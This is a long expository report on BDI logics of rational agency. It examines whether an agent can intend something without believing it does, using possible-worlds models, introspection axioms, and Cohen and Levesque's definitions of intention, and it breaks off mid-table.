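# Intending Something and Believing That One Intends It in Logics of Rational Agency

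## Two states of mind and how logic writes them

Logics of rational agency are formal languages for describing how the beliefs and desires of an agent, human or artificial, lead to its actions. They have formulas for the agent's beliefs, desires and intentions, including its beliefs about its own intentions. An agent may intend something without believing that it does, or believe that it intends something when it does not.

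Both mismatches occur in ordinary life. A woman who has worked at the same firm for nine years is settled on leaving but does not know it. Since January she has turned down every project that runs past June, and she spends her evenings on a portfolio. When a colleague proposes a joint bid for the autumn, she declines without weighing it. Yet if her sister asks whether she means to leave, she sincerely says no. A man, meanwhile, tells his doctor that he intends to give up smoking. He believes this, but he has at most a wish to quit. He has set no date, he buys cigarettes by the carton because they are cheaper that way, and quitting has no effect on anything else he plans.

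### What an intention does

Whether these descriptions are right depends on what an intention is. The logics take their answer largely from the philosopher Michael Bratman, whose *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987) treats intentions as elements of partial plans. Desires and intentions are both pro-attitudes, states that incline a person towards an action. A desire is only a potential influence on what the person does, while an intention is "conduct-controlling", in Bratman's phrase (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention*, 2009). People tend to keep an intention without reconsidering it, and they use it as a starting point when they reason about means.

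*BDI Logics* (Meyer, Broersen and Herzig, 2015), a survey of the field, gives the example of someone who intends to give a lecture in Amsterdam tomorrow. She cancels other plans, makes sure her laptop is in the bag, and goes unless something serious interferes. She doesn't reconsider the decision every hour. People lack the time to work out the best course of action afresh at each moment, so they form intentions in advance and rely on them. According to the survey, an agent abandons an intention only when it has achieved the intention, believes it impossible to achieve, or abandons a further intention that this one served. The intention also shapes later planning. The lecturer has to decide how to get to Amsterdam, and once she has decided to drive, she has no reason to look up trains.

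This last role requires consistency. A person can rationally want to play basketball today and to finish a paper today while knowing that he cannot do both. But as Bratman (1984) points out in *Two Faces of Intention*, the person cannot rationally *intend* both, because his intentions have to fit together into one plan that he could carry out if his beliefs were true.

None of this requires a belief about the intention. To control conduct, a state has to bring about the right actions at the right time. It resists reconsideration if it stays in place while the agent attends to other things, and it shapes planning if it rules out conflicting options and makes the agent work out the means. The beliefs involved are about the world, such as that the two appointments overlap or that the drive takes three hours. The woman at the firm turns down the autumn bid because a state of hers excludes it,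 whether or not she holds any view about that state. The smoker has the belief about his intention but fails the test, because nothing in his conduct or planning corresponds to that belief.

The argument shows that one state can occur without the other, but not that this often happens. People commonly form intentions by deciding, and a decision is normally good enough grounds for saying what one intends. MIT's *Intention* (2015), a seminar handout on the philosopher Sarah Paul's account of self-knowledge, also mentions that believing one has formed an intention strengthens the disposition to act on it. Yet on the same account, a decision can fail to produce the intention, and a history of not following through can outweigh the evidence that the decision provides. The smoker, for example, has only weak evidence that he intends to quit if he has resolved to do so on each of the last five New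 Year's Eves without following through.

A sincere mistake need not involve self-deception, either. Bratman imagines someone playing two video games at once, one with each hand. The player doubts that he will hit either target, and he knows that the machines are linked so that he cannot hit both. It is still sensible for him to try for both. Bratman argues that intending to hit both would be irrational, given what the player knows. Since the player's attitude to the two targets is the same, Bratman concludes that he intends to hit neither and merely intends to try for each. If so, a player who sincerely says "I intend to hit the left one" is wrong about his own intention, simply because he has never had cause to distinguish intending from trying. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, other philosophers allow that it can make sense to intend both, and on their view the player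 is right. So whether someone has misjudged his own intention depends partly on what counts as an intention.

### Three beliefs

Most philosophical writing on intention and belief concerns a different belief from the smoker's. Let φ be a state of affairs, such as the agent's having left her job. The agent may believe that φ will happen, that φ is possible, or that she intends φ.

Philosophers have long disputed whether someone who intends φ must believe that φ will happen. Cognitivists about intention, as Clark uses the term in *Intentions, Intending, and Belief*, hold that intending to do something entails believing that one will do it. Paul Grice noticed that it is odd to assert "I intend to do A, but I might not do it", which supports their view. Cases of doubt count against it. In one that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes from Bratman's book, a man intends to post his bills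 on the way to work, but he knows that he is forgetful and does not believe that he will post them. Cognitivists can reply that he intends only to try. But if he knows how forgetful he is, it is not clear that he even believes he will try.

Far fewer people think that one can intend what one believes to be impossible. In *Intentions*, a chapter on the design of systems with several agents, Singh holds that an agent cannot intend φ while believing that φ will not occur, but can intend φ without believing that φ will occur. Many logics share this middle position. With BEL for "the agent believes that" and INTEND for "the agent intends that", Singh accepts INTEND φ → ¬BEL ¬φ and rejects INTEND φ → BEL φ. ¬BEL ¬φ is weaker than a belief that φ is possible. It requires only that the agent has not ruled φ out, so an agent that has never considered φ satisfies it.

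Neither formula includes BEL(INTEND φ), the belief that one has the intention. A driver who says that he intends to get petrol on the way home, although he might forget, believes that he has the intention but does not believe that he will get petrol. The MIT handout describes such remarks as a retreat from world to mind, because people fall back on reporting an intention just when they are unwilling to predict the action. Someone can also expect to trip over a step without intending to trip or believing that she intends to. Even a cognitivist can therefore accept the case of the woman at the firm, since she may well believe that she will be gone by July and attribute this to staff turnover at such firms.

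### From Bratman's book to a logic

In his 1987 book, Bratman asked how our picture of mind and action changes once we take plans for the future seriously. Philosophers had mostly explained action by beliefs and desires alone, and he argued that intention is a third state that does not reduce to those two. Researchers in artificial intelligence took up his theory because they wanted to specify and build programs that act over time with limited computing power, and such programs face the problem that intentions solve for people. Meyer and colleagues call the theory semi-formal because Bratman isolates the concepts and relates them to one another but gives no formal semantics. Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque supplied one, and Anand Rao and Michael Georgeff supplied another at about the same time. Their systems and the many that followed are called BDI logics, for belief, desire and intention.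 The two founding logics differ in how far they treat intention as a state in its own right. Cohen and Levesque define it in terms of belief, preference, time and action, which is surprising given Bratman's argument against reducing it.

### Possible worlds

A BDI logic describes an agent using possible worlds, which are complete ways things might be. One of them is the actual world. If the agent does not know whether it is raining in Oslo, then it is raining there in some of the worlds that fit its beliefs and not in others. If the agent believes that it is raining in Oslo, then it is raining there in all the worlds that fit its beliefs.

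To make this exact, a logician takes a set W of worlds and stipulates which basic sentences are true at each. An accessibility relation B then leads from each world w to the worlds that fit what the agent believes at w. A second relation, I, leads from w to the worlds that fit what it intends there. The truth conditions have the same form:

- BEL φ is true at w if and only if φ is true at every world u such that B leads from w to u.
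- INTEND φ is true at w if and only if φ is true at every world u such that I leads from w to u.

Singh gives the second condition an intuitive reading. The agent has picked out, from all the courses events might take, the ones it prefers to realise. If it prefers two courses, and q comes about on both but p on only one, then it intends q and does not intend p.

This captures only part of Bratman's idea. The truth condition for INTEND covers what the agent intends at one moment, but not how intentions control conduct or resist reconsideration. Singh handles persistence with separate constraints on how an agent revises its intentions, and leaves the causing of action to the agent's design. Under the truth condition, an agent that intends φ also intends any ψ that φ logically entails, because ψ is true wherever φ is. But a person may intend to have an operation without intending to spend a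 day in hospital, even if the one entails the other. Singh accepts this consequence of the condition for designing systems, but admits that it is a shortcoming for anyone who wants to clarify the concept of intention.

Most of these logics use a standard system for belief, named KD45 after its four axioms. Three of these axioms correspond to conditions on the relation B.

| Axiom | In symbols | In words | Condition on B |
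|---|---|---|---|
| K | (BEL φ ∧ BEL(φ → ψ)) → BEL ψ | The agent believes what follows from its beliefs. | None |
| D | BEL φ → ¬BEL ¬φ | The agent never believes both φ and its negation. | B leads from every world to at least one world. |
| 4 | BEL φ → BEL BEL φ | If the agent believes φ, it believes that it does. | If B leads from w to u and from u to v, it leads from w to v. |
| 5 | ¬BEL φ → BEL ¬BEL φ | If the agent does not believe φ, it believes that it does not. | If B leads from w to u and from w to v, it leads from u to v. |

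The system is an idealisation, since nobody believes all the consequences of what they believe. It allows false beliefs, because it lacks the axiom BEL φ → φ, but the agent is never wrong about its own beliefs. If the agent believes φ, then by axiom 4 it believes that it does. If it does not believe φ, then by axiom 5 it believes that it does not, and by axiom D it cannot also believe that it does. Hence BEL BEL φ and BEL φ are equivalent.

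If intending φ were just believing φ, the same would hold of intention, and neither the woman nor the smoker would be possible. *Intention as Belief (2022)* comes close to this view, proposing that in the fundamental case, intending to do something, believing that one is going to do it and actually being going to do it are the same thing. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it is doubtful that anyone takes intending to be only a belief. On one simple proposal, an intention also needs a desire that guides the action, and the axioms of KD45 allow an agent to be wrong about its desires.

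### The four combinations

When INTEND is a separate operator, the mismatches are easy to construct. Evaluating BEL(INTEND φ) at w takes two steps, first along B to the worlds that fit the agent's beliefs, then along I from each of those worlds. Evaluating INTEND φ at w takes one step, along I. Nothing so far requires the two evaluations to reach the same worlds.

The woman at the firm and the smoker can both be modeled with four worlds, w, u, v and x, where φ is true at v and false at x. The relation B leads from w only to u, and from u only back to u. In the woman's case, the relation I leads from w only to v, and from u only to x. From v and x, both relations lead only back to the same world. At w the agent intends φ, since φ is true at v. At u she does not, since φ is false at x. Because u is the only world that fits what she believes at w, she believes at w that she does not intend φ.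 In the smoker's case, I leads instead from w to x and from u to v, so INTEND φ is false at w and BEL(INTEND φ) is true there. B meets every condition in the table above in both cases. Whether φ is true at u affects neither result, but it does determine whether the agent believes at w that φ will happen. This is another sign that believing φ will happen is separate from intending φ and from believing that one intends it.

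| | BEL(INTEND φ) holds | BEL(INTEND φ) does not hold |
|---|---|---|
| **INTEND φ holds** | The agent intends φ and believes that it does. | Unnoticed intention: the woman who is settled on leaving |
| **INTEND φ does not hold** | False self-ascription: the man who says that he will give up smoking | The agent does not intend φ and does not believe that it does. |

An agent has an unnoticed intention if it intends φ but does not believe that it does. The woman would also deny the intention, so she believes that she lacks it, which is written BEL(¬INTEND φ). By axiom D, an agent that believes it lacks an intention does not also believe that it has it, so anyone who sincerely denies an intention they have belongs in the upper right cell. That cell also includes agents with the intention that have never asked themselves whether they have it or are too simple to have beliefs about their intentions.

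KD45 allows an agent to have both states of mind, either one without the other, or neither. A logic rules out one of these four cases only if it adds an axiom that connects INTEND with BEL, such as an axiom of introspection for intentions.

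## The axioms that join the two states or keep them apart

Three axioms can connect INTEND φ with BEL(INTEND φ). Positive introspection, INTEND φ → BEL(INTEND φ), means that if an agent intends φ, it believes that it does. Negative introspection, ¬INTEND φ → BEL(¬INTEND φ), means that if the agent does not intend φ, it believes that it does not. Accuracy, BEL(INTEND φ) → INTEND φ, means that if the agent believes it intends φ, it does intend φ. If the agent's beliefs are consistent, negative introspection implies accuracy, so an agent with both kinds of introspection intends exactly what it believes it intends.

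### What each axiom requires of the relations

Let B(w) be the set of worlds accessible from w by the belief relation, and I(w) the set accessible from w by the intention relation. INTEND φ holds at w if φ is true at every world in I(w), and BEL(INTEND φ) holds at w if φ is true at every world in I(v) for every v in B(w). Each axiom therefore constrains how I(w) relates to the sets I(v) for v in B(w).

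| Axiom | Condition at every world w | The woman settled on leaving | The smoker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive introspection | I(v) ⊆ I(w) for every v in B(w) | Impossible | Possible |
| Negative introspection | I(w) ⊆ I(v) for every v in B(w) | Possible | Impossible if beliefs are consistent |
| Accuracy | I(w) lies within the union of the sets I(v), for v in B(w) | Possible | Impossible |

Meyer and colleagues state the conditions for the two kinds of introspection, but for preference rather than intention. The condition for accuracy, and the models and proofs below that have no citation, were worked out for this report.

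The same argument works for all three rows. Suppose I(v) ⊆ I(w) for every v in B(w). If φ is true throughout I(w), it is true throughout each I(v), so positive introspection holds. Now suppose the condition fails, so that for some v in B(w), a world u belongs to I(v) but not to I(w). Let φ be true everywhere except at u. Then the agent intends φ at w but not at v, and since v fits its beliefs at w, it does not believe at w that it intends φ. If the condition for negative introspection fails, some u belongs to I(w) but not to I(v) for some v in B(w). If the condition for accuracy fails, some u belongs to I(w) but to none of the sets I(v). In both cases, a formula that is true everywhere except at u again gives a counterexample.

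Negative introspection excludes the smoker but not the woman at the firm, who wrongly thinks that she lacks an intention. The axiom applies only to intentions that the agent lacks, and she has the intention in question. A small change to the four-world model of her case confirms this. In that model, belief leads from w to u, while intention leads from w to v, where φ is true, and from u to x, where φ is false. If intention also leads from u to v, then I(w) lies within I(u) and negative introspection holds, but at w the woman still intends φ and believes that she does not. Likewise, if intention leads from w to v as well as to x in the smoker's model, positive introspection holds and he is still mistaken.

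The choice of axiom also determines what an observer may infer from a sincere answer. Suppose the woman tells her sister that she does not intend to leave. If positive introspection holds and the woman's beliefs are consistent, her sister can conclude that the woman has no such intention, since otherwise the woman would believe that she had it. Similarly, if the smoker tells the doctor that he intends to quit and accuracy holds, the doctor can conclude that he has that intention. Both conclusions are false in the original cases because each observer reasons correctly from an axiom that does not hold of the speaker.

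### A model in which both mismatches occur

KD45 alone implies none of the three axioms. A single two-world model is enough to show this. Suppose Anna has a job offer from a firm in Lisbon, and let p be the statement that she accepts it.

| World | Belief leads to | Intention leads to | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| w | v | w | True |
| v | v | v | False |

At w Anna intends p, because intention leads from w only to w, where p is true. At v she intends ¬p, because intention leads from v only to v, where p is false. Belief leads from w only to v, so at w she believes that she intends ¬p. That is, she has an unnoticed intention to take the job and falsely believes that she intends to decline it.

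Her beliefs satisfy KD45. The belief relation leads from every world to v and only to v, so the conditions for axioms D, 4 and 5 all hold. All three axioms about intention fail at w, because I(w) and I(v) have no world in common.

One could object that Anna is irrational in another way. At w she also believes ¬p, because p is false at v, so she intends something she believes will not happen. Singh's principle INTEND φ → ¬BEL ¬φ rules this out. If the mismatch depended on violating that principle, an ordinary requirement of rationality would be enough to exclude it.

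Adding a third world, u, answers the objection. Let p be true at w and u, and false at v. Belief leads from every world to both u and v, so Anna has not ruled out either course. Intention leads from w only to u, and from u and v only to v. At w she intends to accept but, as in the smaller model, wrongly believes that she intends to decline (¬p), because she does intend to decline at both worlds that fit her beliefs. From every world there is now at least one world that fits both her beliefs and her intentions, so Singh's principle holds throughout.

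### The collapse

Together, the two kinds of introspection make Anna's case impossible. The first of the proof's two parts derives accuracy from negative introspection and axiom D, the consistency of belief.

1. Suppose that the agent believes that it intends φ: BEL(INTEND φ).
2. Suppose also that it does not intend φ: ¬INTEND φ.
3. By negative introspection, it believes that it does not: BEL(¬INTEND φ).
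4. By axiom D, it cannot hold the beliefs in steps 1 and 3 together.
5. So if the agent believes that it intends φ, it intends φ. This is accuracy.

Positive introspection is the converse of accuracy, so together they give the equivalence INTEND φ ↔ BEL(INTEND φ), which is the collapse. Negative introspection gives the left-to-right direction of ¬INTEND φ ↔ BEL(¬INTEND φ). The other direction follows from positive introspection and axiom D, because an agent that has the intention believes that it has it and so cannot believe that it lacks it. The two introspection conditions together make I(v) equal to I(w) for every v in B(w), so the agent has the same intentions in every world compatible with its beliefs as it has in w.

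Axiom D is essential because it rules out inconsistent beliefs. In a possible-worlds logic, no worlds fit the beliefs of an inconsistent agent, so the agent believes everything. It then trivially satisfies both kinds of introspection and believes that it intends φ, whatever φ is.

*Individual and Collective Intentionality* (Herzig and Lorini 2009), the slides for an introductory course, lists both equivalences among the derivable principles of a logic that defines intention from belief and choice. *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture* (Rao and Georgeff 1991) adopts only positive introspection but considers strengthening it to an equivalence, noting that this would reduce the nested formula to the simpler one.

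Negative introspection is a stronger demand than accuracy. Yet in KD45 the difference disappears once the logic has positive introspection, because accuracy then implies negative introspection:

1. Suppose that the agent does not intend φ: ¬INTEND φ.
2. By accuracy, it does not believe that it does: ¬BEL(INTEND φ).
3. By axiom 5, it believes that it does not believe this: BEL(¬BEL(INTEND φ)).
4. Positive introspection is an axiom, so it holds in every world, including those that fit the agent's beliefs. The agent therefore believes it, and also believes its equivalent ¬BEL(INTEND φ) → ¬INTEND φ.
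5. By axiom K, the agent believes that it does not intend φ: BEL(¬INTEND φ).

The agent could go through the reasoning in steps 3 to 5 itself: "If I intended this, I would believe that I did. I don't believe that, so I don't intend it." This reasoning depends on positive introspection. Without that axiom, an agent can satisfy accuracy and still be unsure what it intends. An example is Anna's two-world model, changed so that belief leads from each world to both worlds. At w she still intends to accept, but now she has no belief either way about whether she does. Accuracy holds, because I(w) lies within the union of I(w) and I(v). Negative introspection fails, because she does not intend to decline and does not believe that she lacks this intention.

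### What the agent can believe about its own mismatches

In KD45, an agent can be mistaken about its intentions, but it cannot believe that it is making a particular mistake. Suppose the agent believes "I intend to leave, and I do not believe that I do". By axiom K, it believes both halves. The first belief is BEL(INTEND φ), where φ stands for leaving, and axiom 4 then gives BEL(BEL(INTEND φ)). The second belief is BEL(¬BEL(INTEND φ)). Axiom D rules out holding these last two beliefs together.

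If the smoker believes "I believe that I intend to quit, and I do not", then he believes that he believes that he intends to quit. In KD45 this is equivalent to believing that he intends to quit. But he also believes that he does not intend to quit, and axiom D again rules out holding both beliefs.

The smoker, whose self-ascription is false, also believes that it is correct. BEL(BEL(INTEND φ) → INTEND φ) is a theorem, a formula that holds at every world in every model, so an agent always believes that if he believes he intends φ, then he does intend it. To prove this, suppose first that he believes he intends φ. Then he also believes the weaker conditional. If he does not believe he intends φ, then by axiom 5 he believes that he does not believe it, and he believes the conditional because he believes its first part is false. The proof uses none of the three axioms about intention, so it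 applies to any belief of the agent, not only to beliefs about what he intends.

An agent of this kind will sincerely say that it is right about what it intends, whether or not it is, so there is no point in asking it.

The smoker cannot believe that even one of his self-ascriptions is false, whether or not he can say which. If he has made twelve resolutions and believes of each that it is a real intention, then by axiom K he believes that all twelve are. He cannot also believe that at least one is a mere wish, although this would be sensible modesty for someone with his record. Anna, by contrast, can believe that she has an unnoticed intention, as long as she cannot say what it is. In the model where she is unsure, two worlds fit her beliefs. She intends to accept in one and to decline in the other, and in each she does not believe that she has the intention she has there. She therefore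 believes that she has made up her mind without noticing which way.

Another agent is under no such restriction, because axioms 4 and 5 connect an agent's beliefs with its beliefs about those same beliefs, not with another agent's. Anna's brother can be added to the first two-world model with a belief relation that leads from both worlds only to w, which meets every condition of KD45. He then believes that Anna intends to accept the job but does not believe she intends to accept it, and that she believes she intends to decline it but does not intend to decline it. All of this is true at w. If he tells her, she cannot come to believe all of it while it stays true, because once she believes that she intends to accept the job, it is false that she lacks that belief.

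The brother can suspect Anna of an intention she has not noticed only if the logic lacks the axioms that rule out such intentions. If positive introspection is an axiom, it holds in all the worlds that fit anyone's beliefs, so every agent believes it of every other agent. The brother would then have to believe that Anna either believes she intends to go or does not intend to go. An introspection axiom therefore limits what agents can believe about each other as well as about themselves.

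### Logical omniscience and equivalent descriptions

The proofs have relied on axiom K and on necessitation, the rule that the agent believes every theorem. Together they make the agent logically omniscient. The lecture slides for *An Introduction to Multiagent Systems* state the same consequence for logics of knowledge and call it "not a desirable property".

The possible-worlds condition for INTEND has the same effect on intention. Rao and Georgeff acknowledge that their agent intends every valid formula, because such a formula is true in all worlds. Such an agent intends that it will either rain or not rain in Oslo. Herzig and Lorini reject this result on the grounds that a logical truth is never something still to be achieved. In their logic, an agent intends only what it does not yet believe, so it intends no logical truths, since it already believes them all.

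Omniscience extends to beliefs about intentions even without positive introspection. If φ logically entails ψ, then INTEND φ → INTEND ψ is a theorem, so the agent believes it. An agent that believes it intends φ therefore also believes that it intends ψ. When the smoker wrongly believes that he intends to quit, he also believes that he intends everything that quitting logically entails, and some of these beliefs may be wrong too. With positive introspection, an agent that actually intends to have an operation also believes that it intends each of the operation's logical consequences.

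Rao and Georgeff mention but do not adopt a partial remedy, the minimal-model semantics of the logician Brian Chellas, which allows a logic to give up both axiom K and necessitation. In these models each world comes with a list of sets of worlds, and the agent intends φ if the set of worlds where φ is true is on the list. A larger set that contains this one need not be on the list, so intending φ no longer commits the agent to intending what φ entails. But logically equivalent formulas are true at the same worlds, so an agent that intends φ still intends every formula equivalent to φ. With positive introspection, it also believes that it intends each of them. Herzig and Lorini also keep closure under equivalence, even though their logic does not make an agent intend the side effects it foresees.

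This remaining closure matters for self-knowledge because people recognise their intentions under some descriptions and not others. A logic in which equivalent descriptions are interchangeable cannot represent someone who has an intention under the description she would give but not under an equivalent one.

### Hyperintensional intention

An operator is hyperintensional if it can distinguish formulas that are true at exactly the same worlds. Khaitovich and Özgün (2025), in *Hyperintensional Intention*, argue that INTEND has to be hyperintensional. They give two reasons why someone might intend φ without intending a consequence or an equivalent of it. The first is ignorance, which a more idealised agent would not have. A person may intend to keep to a vegan diet without intending to avoid cysteine, because she does not know what cysteine is or that it comes from animal products. The second,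 which they take from earlier work by Bob Beddor and Simon Goldstein, is that one can intend only what one believes one has control over. This constraint applies even to perfect reasoners, so closure fails for intention even as an idealisation.

One example concerning equivalence is a dental patient who will certainly lose his teeth without treatment and has a 50% chance of losing them with it. In agreeing to the treatment, he intends to save his teeth with a 50% chance but does not intend to lose them with a 50% chance, although he knows that the two are equivalent. In another example, a citizen pays her taxes to a monarch who, given the customs of the country, necessarily spends the money on ceremonies. She intends that her taxes are paid but need not intend that her paid taxes are spent on ceremonies, even though one is true exactly when the other is.

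In the tax case, the citizen can prevent the monarch from spending her taxes on ceremonies by not paying, so in one sense she controls both outcomes equally. The argument needs a stricter notion of control, on which someone controls an outcome only if her actions are central to explaining why it comes about. Khaitovich and Özgün refer to such accounts but do not analyze explanation, and they list a formal treatment of control as future work.

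Another of their examples relies on attention rather than control. A station clerk has 48 tickets for trains that leave each of two platforms once an hour. A customer asks for train (2;13), which leaves platform 2 at 13:00. The clerk knows this and picks out the right ticket. He intends that the customer gets a ticket for train (2;13). But the departure time played no part in what he had to decide, so on their view he does not intend that she gets a ticket for a train leaving at 13:00.

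The logic captures this by adding a second condition to the usual one. Its models contain decision problems as well as worlds, and some problems are parts of others. Each formula has a set of problems that bringing it about at least partly solves, and each world has one problem that the agent is working on there. The agent intends φ at w if φ is true in every world that fits its intentions and bringing φ about at least partly solves its problem at w.

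Closure under equivalence can fail even in a model with a single world. Let p and q both be true at that world, so they are trivially equivalent there. Suppose there are two problems, neither part of the other, and a larger problem that combines them. If p is a solution to the first problem, q to the second and both to the combination, then an agent working only on the first intends p but does not intend q.

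Much of the ordinary logic of intention remains. Intentions are consistent, and an agent that intends φ and intends ψ intends both together. It also intends a necessary consequence of what it intends, provided that the consequence is a partial solution to its problem. Whether a formula meets that condition depends only on its atomic sentences, so equivalent formulas built from the same atomic sentences remain interchangeable. The logic therefore gives the desired answer about the dental patient only if the example is translated with separate atomic sentences for saving the teeth with a 50% chance and losing them with a 50% chance.

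The language has no belief operator, so BEL(INTEND φ) is not a formula of this logic. Its intention operator applies only to formulas that do not contain that operator. Khaitovich and Özgün list adding belief as a next step. If one adds a KD45 belief operator, the collapse still occurs, because its proof uses facts about belief and the two introspection axioms but not the truth condition of INTEND. The results about what an agent can believe of itself still hold for the same reason.

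What follows from an intention, or from the belief that one has it, does change. The clerk can intend to hand over a ticket for train (2;13) and believe that he intends this without also believing that he intends to hand over a ticket for 13:00.

The addition also allows an agent to be wrong about his intentions in a new way. Suppose the clerk is right about which worlds fit his intentions, in that the same worlds fit them in fact and in every world that fits his beliefs, but he is mistaken about the problem he was solving. That evening someone asks him whether he meant to put the customer on the 13:00 train. He knows that (2;13) leaves at 13:00, thinks the departure time was part of what he was deciding, and sincerely says yes. If the logic is right about the clerk, this self-ascription is false. A logic with only the usual condition for INTEND cannot describe the mistake.

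### The case for each axiom

Meyer and colleagues call the two kinds of introspection natural for preference and extend them to intention. In their example, someone who intends to go to Paris is aware that he intends to, and someone who doesn't intend to go is aware that he doesn't. They offer little argument beyond this example, and the reasons one might give for each axiom differ.

The best argument for positive introspection is that a planning agent sometimes has to review its plans. To ask whether to keep an intention, or to tell a partner about it, the agent has to represent the intention as its own. If it didn't believe it had the intention, it could not deliberately reconsider it, however bad the plan had become. But this argument supports the axiom only for intentions the agent has reason to review, and as a description of people the axiom is false in cases like the woman's. The axiom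 is even more demanding in a logic with closure under entailment, where she would need a belief about every consequence of her plan.

Negative introspection is plausible for an agent that keeps a complete record of its intentions. If it searches the record and doesn't find an intention, it can conclude that the intention doesn't exist, just as a man concludes that he has no older brother because he would have heard of one. If the record has gaps, however, the same search can lead the agent to deny intentions it has. The woman tells her sister no because she looks back over the year and finds no decision to leave.

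Negative introspection also requires a vast number of beliefs, because the agent must have one for each intention it lacks, whereas positive introspection requires one only for each intention it has. The vegan who has never heard of cysteine would have to believe that she does not intend to avoid it. This may be harmless in a program that can compute such answers when queried, but it is not a credible description of what people believe.

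A simple agent without beliefs about its intentions satisfies Accuracy, because the axiom requires no beliefs. Accuracy is useful as an ideal because people who plan together rely on what the others say they intend, and a sincere announcement is reliable if the axiom holds. The axiom also fits the ordinary case, in which a decision is good evidence of an intention, but it doesn't fit the smoker's case.

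Someone might accept positive introspection because agents review their plans, accept accuracy because decisions are good evidence, and still reject negative introspection because of the vegan. KD45 rules out this combination. Axiom 5 forces the extra beliefs on her, and without it the combination is consistent. In a model where both relations lead from w to w and v, and from v only to v, positive introspection and accuracy hold and negative introspection fails. Without axiom 5, the logic would no longer attribute the belief about cysteine to the vegan, but positive introspection would still rule out the woman, and accuracy would still rule out the smoker.

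## Cohen and Levesque's logic of 1990

*Intention is choice with commitment* (Cohen and Levesque, 1990) defines intention from belief, goals, time and action, instead of giving it its own accessibility relation as Anna's models do. Whether an agent knows what it intends therefore depends on whether it knows the parts of the definition. It is always right about the parts that are its own present beliefs, but it can be wrong about its goals and about a clause that concerns what it will do months later.

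### Worlds as courses of events

Creel (2005), in *Intention Is Commitment with Expectation*, a master's thesis that restates the logic in order to repair it, begins with time. A world is a complete course of events that never branches, so each world has exactly one future. A formula is true or false at a world and a moment, and the agent's beliefs and goals can change from one moment to the next. The logic has these expressions for actions and time:

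| Expression | Meaning |
|---|---|
| HAPPENS a | The action a comes next. |
| DONE a | The action a has just finished. |
| a; b | a followed by b |
| φ? | A test, which takes no time and succeeds only if φ is true at that moment |
| ◇φ | φ is true now or at some later moment. |
| □φ | φ is true now and always from now on. |
| LATER φ | φ is false now and true at some later moment. |
| BEFORE(φ, ψ) | If ψ is ever true from now on, φ has been true by then. |

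HAPPENS(a; φ?), for example, means that a is about to happen and φ will be true directly afterwards. In the definitions of intention, the actions are always the agent's own.

### Goals and realism

The belief relation B meets the usual conditions for KD45. The goal relation G links each world to the courses of events that the agent has implicitly chosen, and GOAL φ is true if φ is true on all of them. G must link every world to at least one course of events, which keeps the agent's goals consistent, but it need not satisfy the conditions behind axioms 4 and 5.

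One constraint, realism, links the two relations by requiring every course that fits the agent's goals to fit its beliefs as well (G(w) ⊆ B(w)). The agent can choose only among courses that it has not ruled out. Whatever is true on all the courses in B(w) is true on any selection of them, so BEL φ → GOAL φ. If Anna believes that it will rain in Lisbon tomorrow, then that rain is one of her goals. GOAL therefore doesn't mean wanting. Meyer and colleagues call the state a realistic preference and add that someone convinced that φ is true now may still prefer φ to be false at some later point.

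### From a goal to an intention

An agent has an achievement goal if it has chosen courses on which φ is still to come and believes that φ is not true yet:

- A-GOAL φ = GOAL(LATER φ) ∧ BEL ¬φ

A persistent goal is an achievement goal with a clause about giving up:

- P-GOAL φ = A-GOAL φ ∧ BEFORE(BEL φ ∨ BEL □¬φ, ¬GOAL(LATER φ))

Under the added clause, the agent drops the goal only if it has come to believe that φ is true or that φ will never be true. Rao and Georgeff describe such an agent as fanatically committed. They mention a milder variety in the same theory, relativised commitment, which also lets the agent drop the goal when it believes that some specified condition holds. Anna could then give up learning Portuguese once she believes that the job in Lisbon, her only reason for learning it, has gone to someone else.

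Intentions are persistent goals with a particular kind of object. There is one definition for actions and another for states of affairs:

- INTEND1 a = P-GOAL(DONE(BEL(HAPPENS a)?; a))
- INTEND2 φ = P-GOAL(∃e DONE([BEL ∃e′ HAPPENS(e′; φ?) ∧ ¬GOAL ¬HAPPENS(e; φ?)]?; e; φ?))

An agent that intends to do an action a is committed to reaching a moment when it has just done a and, immediately before doing it, believed that it was about to. The belief is required so that doing a by accident doesn't fulfill the commitment. If Anna intends to sign a contract and then signs it unknowingly in a pile of other papers, she hasn't yet done what she was committed to doing.

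INTEND2 is more complicated because the agent may not know how it will bring φ about. The agent is committed to having made φ true by some sequence of actions e. Just before starting on e, it must believe that some sequence of its actions will result in φ, though this need not be e. Its goals must also allow e to result in φ. Suppose a man intends to wake his neighbour by ringing the bell, but on the way to the door he falls down the stairs and the noise wakes the neighbour. He believed that something he was about to do would wake the neighbour, but his goals did not allow for doing so by falling, because on every course of events he had chosen he walked down the stairs and rang the bell. He has therefore woken his neighbour without fulfilling the intention.

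Meyer and colleagues give a simpler version, in which an agent intends φ if it has φ as a persistent goal and believes that it will eventually achieve φ through its own action.

Under these definitions, according to Creel's summary of the logic of persistent goals, an agent can have φ as a persistent goal without having ψ as one, even if φ entails ψ. A patient who knows that she is in hospital can have a persistent goal of being operated on there, but not of being in hospital, since she doesn't believe that this is still to come. The same reasoning applies to her beliefs about her goals, so a false belief about one goal no longer implies a false belief about every consequence of that goal. Creel notes, however, that Cohen and Levesque admit that their solution to the problem of side effects is imperfect.

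### The beliefs inside the definition

Intending to do a involves beliefs at three times. The agent now believes that it has not just done a in the required way. In the courses of events it has chosen, it believes shortly before acting that it is about to do a. If it ever abandons the goal, it believes by then either that it has succeeded or that it never will. These beliefs are all about actions and outcomes, and none is a belief that the agent has a goal, a commitment or an intention.

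The woman who is settled on leaving her firm fits the definition. She believes she has not resigned, and she has not ruled out resigning, as realism requires. On every course of events she has chosen, there is a morning when she believes she is about to hand in her letter, and then she does. If she also keeps the goal for long enough, she intends to resign, whatever she tells her sister. Even on that morning, the definition requires only that she predict her next action, which she could do without believing that she had ever intended it.

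Because belief obeys KD45, she is right about whether she believes that she has not yet resigned, which is the present belief the definition requires. If she is wrong about her intention, she must be wrong about her goals or about how long she will keep them.

### Whether the agent knows its goals

Realism relates G(w) only to B(w), at the same world. Introspection requires G(w) to match G(v) at the worlds v that fit the agent's beliefs, which realism doesn't guarantee. Anna's three-world model shows this if we replace its intentions with goals. Suppose that it is Monday and she has until Friday to answer the firm in Lisbon. On v1 she accepts on Friday, on v2 she declines on Friday, and on w, the actual course, the firm withdraws its offer on Thursday. Let p be the statement that she will accept.

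| World | Belief leads to | Goals lead to | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| w | v1, v2 | v1 | False |
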